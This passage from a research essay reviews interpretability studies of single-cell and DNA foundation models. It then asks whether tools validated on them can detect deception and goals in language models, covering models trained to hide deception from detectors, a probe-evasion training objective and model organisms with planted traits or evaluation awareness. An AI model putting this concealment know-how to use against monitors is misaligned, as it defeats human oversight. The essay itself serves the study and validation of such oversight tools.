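Attention is only one part of a transformer, so information about gene regulation could be elsewhere in the activations. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for it by training an SAE on every layer of both models. This gave 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

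To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and checked whether they overlapped with groups of genes in five databases more than they would by chance. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one group, such as genes involved in cell division. Genes that work together are often expressed together, so these matches fit a model that has learned only correlations just as well as one that has learned causes.

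Kendiukhov also deleted 50 well-labelled Geneformer features, one at a time. The median feature affected the model's output for genes matching its label 2.36 times as much as for other genes. Some of this difference is built into the test, because deleting a feature directly changes the activations only for genes where it was active, and its label comes from those same genes. Deleting random features with the same pattern of activity would be a fairer comparison. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, so deletion affected matching genes no more than other genes, but Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same expression value because the original values were missing.

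For a harder test, Kendiukhov took perturbation data from K562 cells in which biologists had silenced one of 100 genes, ran it through Geneformer and recorded which features changed. At least one feature changed for 92 of the genes. For the 48 silenced genes that were transcription factors in TRRUST, Kendiukhov checked whether the features that changed were associated with the transcription factor's known targets. They were for only three of the 48 (6.2%).

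The low score might have been due to training the SAE only on K562 cells, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from several human tissues. The number of matches rose to five of 48 (10.4%), but none of the original three was among them. This pattern looks like chance, because if each test had a false-positive rate of 5%, 48 tests would produce an average of 2.4 false matches even if no feature encoded regulation.

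Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than the SAE, but the second SAE rules out only one alternative explanation. Each silenced gene was represented by just 20 cells, and an average of 2.5 features responded, so there was little chance of recognising a set of targets. TRRUST is also incomplete, and the SAE could have spread the effects of one transcription factor across many features, as happened with the chess model.

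### A map of blood-cell development

Goodfire's report of an evolutionary tree in Evo 2 inspired a search for a similar structure in scGPT. Blood cells develop from stem cells in a series of branching steps, and biologists have mapped the main branches. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that scGPT contains a map of this process in about eight to ten dimensions.

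The search began with an automated loop in which one AI system proposed and tested hypotheses and another reviewed them. The hypotheses varied in the biological process, the part of scGPT examined and the method of fitting a shape. Dozens failed before one about blood-cell development passed thresholds fixed in advance.

The method that succeeded is a form of fitted RSA. It multiplies a list of 1,200 numbers describing a cell by matrices from scGPT's attention heads, then trains a projection into ten dimensions so that the angles between cell types match the number of developmental steps separating them. Like any fitted RSA, it can be tested fairly only on held-out cells.

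Kendiukhov tested it on several panels of cells. The table shows the correlation between predicted and known developmental distances, first for held-out donors and then for held-out branches of the tree. Trustworthiness measures how well the projection keeps neighbouring cells together.

| Panel | Trustworthiness | Held-out donors | Held-out branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cells | 0.979 | 0.496 | 0.382 |
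| Lung cells | 0.617 | 0.687 | 0.058 |
| Other cells from the same atlas | 0.985 | 0.596 | 0.453 |

The lung panel failed, and the successful external panel came from Tabula Sapiens, the atlas that also supplied the original cells. Kendiukhov got stronger evidence of transfer from a separate panel of immune cells from seven cohorts, where the correlation was 0.50 with the projection kept fixed. The trustworthiness of 0.993 on that panel is weak evidence about developmental order, since a projection can keep neighbours together without arranging them in that order.

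A wide search is more likely to find something by chance. One threshold was *p* ≤ 0.001 on a permutation test. If 50 independent hypotheses were all false, the probability that at least one would pass this test is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. The other thresholds and the new cells reduce the risk further, so the map is unlikely to be due to luck alone. A confound is more plausible, because cells at similar stages of development express similar genes, and almost any transformation of gene expression will preserve some of that similarity. Fitting the same projection to the original expression data, or to random matrices in place of scGPT's, would show what the model contributes.

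Luck is a greater concern for the claim that one attention head carries most of the map. Kendiukhov tested all 96 of scGPT's heads, and head 5 in layer 2 had the highest correlation, 0.634 after adjusting for donor and tissue. A pooled version using several heads scored 0.605. But Kendiukhov chose the head using the same external cells that produced the 0.634. The highest of 96 random values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above their average. If all the heads were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score would be about 0.025 above average, which is close to the 0.029 gap between the single head and the pooled version. Choosing the head with one group of donors and scoring it on another would remove this bias.

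Kendiukhov also turned the map into a standalone tool and compared it with existing methods for analyzing cells. When the tool put cells in developmental order, its average correlation with the known order, ignoring direction, was 0.439. The best existing method, a standard program called Palantir, scored 0.331. However, the tool had learned from developmental distances based on the same scheme used for scoring, while Palantir infers an order from the expression data. The 88 comparisons also reused only 15 test donors, so they provide less independent evidence than the very small *p*-values suggest.

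Results for identifying cell types were mixed. The tool was best at distinguishing two kinds of T cell, but Palantir or the original expression data did better on several other measures. Kendiukhov also trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network, on scGPT's ordinary summary of each cell. The tool did significantly better than this MLP did on six of eight measures. Against an MLP trained directly on gene expression, which is a more relevant comparison for judging what scGPT adds, the tool was better on only three and worse on two. When a method had to find the branches without labels, the original expression data gave better results than the tool did.

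A compressed version of the tool illustrates the problem with testing components separately. When Kendiukhov removed its 64 parts one at a time, four of them accounted for 66% of the total effect. But a version with only those four identified a cell's branch with 57% accuracy, averaged over branches, compared with 82% for all 64.

### Evidence from other researchers

Kendiukhov wrote all three studies alone, and they share models, databases and some cells, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Other researchers could start by running the perturbation test on the features from *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025).

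Independent tests of the models' predictions help interpret the negative results. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that none of five foundation models predicted the effects of perturbations better than simple linear methods. Csendes and colleagues found that averaging the training examples beat scGPT. If the models can't predict what happens when biologists silence a gene, a tool that finds little knowledge of regulation in them may be right.

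However, Geneformer's developers used it to identify a transcription factor important in heart muscle cells, and laboratory experiments confirmed the finding. The models' developers have mostly tested them after further training on a specific task, while independent groups have often tested them without it, so their results may not conflict.

Nobody has shown that either model contains the regulatory knowledge the tools were meant to detect, so the tools' sensitivity remains unknown. Kendiukhov suggests training future models on perturbation experiments. Such a model would be a useful test case if it accurately predicted the effects of silencing genes it hadn't encountered in training and clearly beat the gene-level baselines. A tool that found no regulatory knowledge in that model would probably be failing to detect knowledge the model has.

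## Whether a tool that passes can be trusted on deception or goals

Suppose an interpretability tool has passed every control in phylogeny, physics and chemistry, and it then indicates that a language model is deceiving someone. None of those controls involved deception, so whether a developer should believe the result depends on whether the tool's success with scientific concepts carries over to deception.

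### Why the results might carry over

A linear probe computes the same kind of weighted sum on a cell model as on a language model, and both models may be transformers. Many of the errors in the scientific tests also came from the tools' mathematics rather than the subject matter. A search through thousands of features will produce chance matches whether the label is "nitrate" or "deceptive". A control that catches this error in a chemistry model should catch it in a language model too.

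But some tools can't run in both settings. The logit lens, for example, translates activations into the words they make more likely. Evo 2's vocabulary is mostly the letters A, C, G and T, so the logit lens could return little else. Scientific models are better suited to testing probes, SAEs, steering and geometric methods.

In science, a failure is usually more informative than a success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that measures the wavelengths in light. Physicists can test it on hydrogen, whose wavelengths they know. They have more reason to believe its other results if it reproduces those wavelengths, and good reason to question its other results if it doesn't.

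An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a tool has a 50% chance of working on deception. Tools that work on deception pass the scientific tests 95% of the time, and tools that don't still pass 70% of the time, because the tests are easier. A pass then raises the probability that the tool works on deception from 50% to only 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%. If the tests were hard enough that only 20% of the tools that fail on deception passed, a pass would raise the probability to 83%. How much a pass raises the probability depends on how often tools that fail on deception pass the tests anyway. As in cell biology, a failure counts against a tool only if the model had learned the fact.

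### Where deception differs from a scientific fact

A program can tell from a molecule's structure whether it contains a carboxylic acid, but whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends. Some scientific concepts also depend on context. The letter `O` in a SMILES string can belong to an acid or an alcohol, and a gene may affect another gene in one type of cell but not in another. A tool that can't handle these cases is unlikely to handle deception. Success on them is weaker evidence that it can, because the input contains everything that determines the chemical group but may not contain a model's intentions.

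Scientific facts may also be easier to find because they matter throughout training. Ancestry affects nearly every stretch of DNA, and a planet's distance from the sun affects every step of its orbit, whereas a language model may rarely have reason to deceive. Researchers can test the effect of rarity by choosing uncommon concepts, such as nitrates in molecules. They could also retrain a model several times, with fewer nitrates in the data each time, and measure how quickly each tool's sensitivity falls. It will probably fall, since even the best SAE in the earlier test on artificial activations recovered far fewer features when some were rare.

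Deception also comes in degrees, from a misleading emphasis to an outright lie. A tool tested only on present-or-absent labels may do badly with intermediate cases. Evolutionary distance and the rotation of a fluid are continuous quantities, so researchers can use them to check whether a tool's output rises steadily with the quantity it is meant to measure.

Concealment is harder to reproduce. A DNA model gains nothing from hiding the tree of life, but training could reward a language model for hiding deception. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector flags it, the model may learn to deceive in ways that the detector misses. Researchers could put similar pressure on a chemical model by training it to minimise

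*L* = *L*_prediction − λ*L*_probe

where *L*_prediction is the model's error on its normal task, *L*_probe is the error of a probe for some chemical group, and λ sets the strength of the pressure. The model would do best by making its predictions accurate and the probe inaccurate. If the predictions still depended on the chemical group, researchers would know that the information was there and could check whether other tools found it. This would test concealment from a particular probe. It wouldn't test a model that knows about monitoring in general and plans around it, which a chemical model can't do.

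The hardest difference to remove is that a goal is a property of the model, while ancestry and chemical groups are properties of its input. A few properties of scientific models can also be known exactly. For example, researchers can calculate how confident a DNA model is in its next letter and whether its prediction will be wrong, then test whether a tool can recover these facts from an earlier layer. But confidence is much simpler than a goal, so success would be only limited evidence that the tool can detect goals.

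Scientific models also differ from language models in their inputs and usually in their size. The tests of the periodic table in Llama 3.1 70B avoid both problems because they use a large language model, and their questions still have exact answers. But a model can recall an element's atomic number without representing what the user believes.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends formal causal methods to work out when a result from one setting should hold in another. These methods rely on assumptions about what the two settings share. For a probe, one assumption might be that training stores ancestry and deception in similar ways, for instance along a single direction. Nobody has shown this, so researchers can't derive a tool's accuracy on deception from its accuracy on DNA.

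### Substitute signals in physics

Physicists faced a similar problem in the early 1970s. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had built a detector for gravitational waves, which Einstein's theory predicts but nobody had yet observed. The detector was a large aluminium bar with sensors that recorded tiny vibrations. In 1969, Weber claimed to detect about seven waves a day, over a thousand times the rate that physicists expected. Other groups built their own detectors and found nothing.

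Nobody had a confirmed gravitational wave to test with, so Weber's critics instead injected pulses of known energy into their bars and showed that their detectors detected the pulses. Weber admitted that his detector was 20 times less efficient at detecting them.

The sociologist Harry Collins used this case to describe the "experimenters' regress". To find out whether gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, physicists need a good detector, but to judge whether a detector is good, they need to know whether it should be detecting waves. Calibration seems to break the circle, but in a passage quoted by Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Collins writes that it assumes "near identity of effect" between the substitute and the real signal. The pulses entered at one end of the bar, for example, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. In a note on his own chapter, Collins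 says that Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had refused to accept the pulses as a fair test.

Weber did argue that real waves lasted longer than the pulses, and that his method was better for long signals. His analysis used only the strength of the bar's vibrations, while his critics' analysis also used their phase (their position within each cycle). Franklin (2004) replies in *Doing Much About Nothing* that the critics reanalysed their data using Weber's method and still found no waves. One of them, Drever, also tested a detector with pulses of different shapes and lengths. It was less sensitive to long pulses, but a search for long waves found nothing. Drever concluded that every experiment had a loophole, but that together the experiments closed most of them because they were different.

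Franklin also writes that "a force is a force" and that nobody at the time questioned whether the pulses were a suitable substitute. But Feiten, summarizing Collins's book, mentions a researcher who did question this and tried to calibrate a detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar instead. Collins complains that Franklin misreads him as calling Weber's critics irrational. He claims that physicists could have disputed the resemblance between the pulses and the waves, so calibration alone didn't have to end the argument.

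In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin says that the gravitational-wave case is unusual and that physicists normally work hard to show that a doubtful substitute is adequate. *Doing Much About Nothing* describes a good example. In 1985, the physicist Simpson reported evidence of a heavy neutrino, which would produce a small kink in the energies of electrons from radioactive decay. Several groups looked for the kink and did not find it, and critics asked whether the groups' instruments could have detected it.

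A team at Argonne National Laboratory answered this by adding a little radioactive carbon to its radioactive sulphur, which distorted the energies by a known amount. From the distortion, the team estimated that carbon produced 1.4% of the decays, close to the 1.34% found by a separate measurement. The distortion was smoother than the kink a heavy neutrino would have caused, so it was harder to detect. The team then found no kink in pure sulphur, which was strong evidence that the heavy neutrino didn't exist.

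Interpretability researchers would similarly like to test their tools on concepts that are at least as hard to detect as deception. The Argonne team could calculate the shape of the kink it was looking for, but nobody can calculate what deception looks like in a model's activations, so Collins's objection is more serious for interpretability than for the neutrino experiments. Researchers can respond as Drever did, by varying the substitute. If a tool still works when the concept is rare, when it depends on context and when the model has been trained to hide it, there are fewer ways deception could differ enough from the test concepts to escape detection.

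Weber's critics also injected their pulses into the same bars they used to look for waves. The equivalent for a language model is to plant a known trait in it.

### Planting traits in language models

Model organisms are closer to the target than scientific models because they are language models and because researchers can choose a trait that resembles the one they worry about. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a special marker when it recognises that someone is testing it, without saying so in words. The marker gives researchers a label for this recognition, which is normally unlabelled.

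The label isn't perfect, because the model produces the marker reliably only with a particular system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). The original model also sometimes mentioned being tested when it received prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, so researchers can't assume that a model given these prompts doesn't suspect a test. A tool might also detect the model preparing to write the marker, which an ordinary model wouldn't do.

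Planting a trait takes special training, and this can affect how easy the trait is to detect. *The Model Organism Lottery*, from July 2026, measured how much the choice of training method matters. The researchers gave small language models one of three harmless traits:

- Some believed eight false facts about baking cakes, for example that the oven should be at 450°F instead of 350°F.
- Some favoured Italian dishes whenever the conversation was about food.
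- Some brought up submarines whenever the conversation was about the military.

The researchers planted traits in three main ways. They trained the model to imitate conversations that displayed the trait, trained it on documents such as news articles that took the trait for granted, or showed it pairs of responses and trained it to prefer the one with the trait. They used each of these alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data, which made six methods. For the seventh, they rebuilt the preference-training stage that the developers of OLMo, an open language model, had originally used, and worked the trait into its data. This "integrated" method is meant to resemble how a trait might arise by accident.

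The team produced 61 models from OLMo and Google's Gemma, each with about a billion parameters. A strong trait should be easier to detect than a weak one, so they adjusted the training until the models with each trait displayed it about equally often. Most models' rates were within six percentage points of the integrated version's. On unrelated prompts, the traits appeared in 0.14% of responses on average.

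The researchers then tried to detect the traits from the models' activations, mostly using prompts unrelated to the traits. The table shows results for the logit lens on OLMo models with the submarine trait. The lens is applied to the difference between the trained model's activations and the original model's, and the score is the total probability it gives to words related to the trait.

| Training method | Responses with the trait | Score at layer 14 | Score at layer 15 |
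|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preferences | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preferences with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preferences alone | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

All five models displayed the trait about equally often, but at layer 15 the highest score was 20 times the lowest. The ranking of the training methods depended on the layer, since the model trained on conversations alone scored highest at layer 15 and lowest at layer 14. The scores also depended on comparison with the original model. Applying the lens directly to the trained models' activations gave no score above 0.00002 at layer 15. An auditor looking for a goal that a model acquired during its main training may have no suitable original to compare it with.

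Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also gave very different results for different training methods. Another language model, which didn't know the trait, tried to identify it from the oracle's answers and succeeded 41.1% of the time on average. The integrated models were consistently among the hardest to read with activation oracles, and usually among the hardest with steering too.

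The traits became even harder to detect when the researchers passed them on to new models. They trained a fresh Gemma model to imitate the responses of an OLMo model with the trait, or the other way round. The new models displayed the trait about as often as the ones they imitated, but the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%, and to only 5.6% when the imitated model had learned from preferences. The reason may be that the data for planting traits has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations, while the new models learned from more ordinary-looking responses. If so, some of the tools' success with model organisms comes from a confound, the traces of the training data.

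Other changes had no consistent effect. Adding unrelated data made the oracles clearly less successful in two of eight comparisons and clearly more successful in two, and made little difference in four. Changing the source of the submarine trait's training data changed the scores even though the models displayed the trait equally often. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training methods produced the most detectable traits. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the main results, but the team tested this only with the cake trait, which was hard to detect in most of the models.

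SAEs did badly on unrelated prompts, with a detection in only one of the 12 models tested. The researchers counted a result as a detection if it exceeded a threshold meant to exclude 95% of chance results. Even if none of the traits were detectable, the probability of at least one detection in 12 independent tests would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. On prompts about the military, the SAE gave a clear signal for all five submarine models, so it could help an auditor who already knew which topic to look at.

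The experiment doesn't show how well any of these tools would detect deception, because the traits were harmless and the models were probably too small for sophisticated deception. It also shows that a tool's score on one model organism may depend more on how that organism was trained than on the tool.

### Whether more realistic organisms would help

Part of the variation may come from damage to the models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that training a model on one narrow trait can harm its other abilities. The paper examines 80 released models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On average, these models scored only 86% as well as the original model in ordinary conversation. Retraining them using preferences restored much of what they had lost. The models whose knowledge and conversation improved most also tended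 to become easier to read with the logit lens.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). This seems to conflict with the finding that the more realistic integrated method made traits harder to detect, but the two studies measure realism differently. Wang and colleagues measured how much the model still resembled the original, while the other study's measure was how the trait entered the model. The integrated models were also hard to read mainly with oracles and steering, and results with the logit lens were more mixed.

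The pattern didn't hold for every trait. Wang and colleagues also trained models to give biased medical answers based on a patient's gender, age or race, and had an AI agent try to discover the bias. For race, the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, revealed more about the bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). For gender, it revealed less in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). Adding an honesty direction to the activations helped the agent find the racial bias but made it slightly worse at finding the age bias.

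These are only correlations, and Wang and colleagues warn that developers could train models to score well on measures of realism without making them more realistic. Merging a model organism's parameters with those of the original model restored most of its abilities, but this can't show that a naturally acquired bias would look the same inside the model.

Researchers can confirm from a model organism's behaviour that it has the trait they trained into it, but that training may have made the trait unusually easy or hard to detect. A scientific model learns its subject through ordinary training, but the concepts are less like deception, and researchers often can't be sure the model has learned them. Networks compiled from known programs avoid both uncertainties, but they are even less like a deployed language model.

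### Ranking the same tools in both settings

Researchers could test directly whether results carry over by using the same tools on scientific models and model organisms. If the tools that do best in science also do best at finding planted traits, then scientific tests would be a useful way to choose tools for auditing language models. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose tools that work on both kinds of model, such as several types of probe and SAE, and fix their settings in advance.
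2. Score each tool on scientific models from several fields, using facts that the models demonstrably use.
3. Score each tool on model organisms with several traits, planting each trait by several methods.
4. Rank the tools on every test and compare the rankings.

Comparing tools would require scores that measure the same thing. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports a success rate for oracles, a rating from 1 to 5 for steering and a probability for the logit lens, so its results can't directly show which is best. A better measure would be each tool's sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate.

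Kendall's *W* is a standard measure of agreement between several rankings. If *m* tests each rank *k* tools without ties, then

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*k*³ − *k*))

To find *S*, researchers add up each tool's ranks, subtract the average total from each tool's total, and add up the squares of the differences. *W* is 1 if every test gives the same ranking, and averages 1/*m* if the rankings are random. Researchers should calculate *W* separately for the scientific tests and for the model organisms before comparing the two groups. If the best tools differ from one model organism to another, no scientific test can predict all the model organisms' rankings.

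The experiment would also need enough tools to distinguish a real relationship from chance. Five tools can be ranked in 120 ways. If the tools' results on scientific models were unrelated to their results on model organisms, the two overall rankings would still have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 in five of those 120 cases (4.2%). With five tools, only near-perfect agreement would be convincing at a 5% significance threshold, while with ten, a correlation of about 0.56 would be enough.

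*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) used eight tools to rank nine language models by how biased they were, and the rankings agreed no better than chance. With a sample this small, the measure of agreement, *W*, had to exceed 0.23 to be significant, so the study could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. The results also don't show whether the tools were unreliable or were measuring different kinds of bias. Repeating each measurement would help distinguish these explanations, and the same applies to interpretability tools.

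*Position* (2026) applied five interpretability methods to three DNA models to identify which letters mattered most for predicting where certain proteins attach to DNA. The methods agreed poorly with one another for every model and protein studied, so at least some of them must be wrong or measuring different things. Agreement alone can't show which method is best, because ranking them requires scoring each one against known answers.

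*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 30 SAEs for each of three language models and compared their ranking on interpretability with their ranking on steering. Researchers could similarly train many SAEs of different designs for each scientific model and each model organism, and check whether the same designs rank highest on both kinds of model. This would give them far more than five tools to rank, though the results would apply only to SAEs.

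Strong agreement between the two settings would help developers choose a tool, but they still wouldn't know how often that tool is wrong. The best of ten tools could still miss most planted traits. A tool that reliably finds planted traits could also miss deception that a model learned in some other way.

A smaller version of the experiment could test the tools on facts about the periodic table that a single language model has learned, then test them again on copies of that model with a planted trait. The architecture, size and type of input would stay the same, so researchers could attribute any change in the tools' rankings to the concept being tested or to the training that planted the trait. To separate these two causes, they could also use the same training methods to plant a false scientific fact, such as a wrong atomic number. If the tools ranked differently on the planted fact than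 on facts the model had learned naturally, the planting would be a likely cause.
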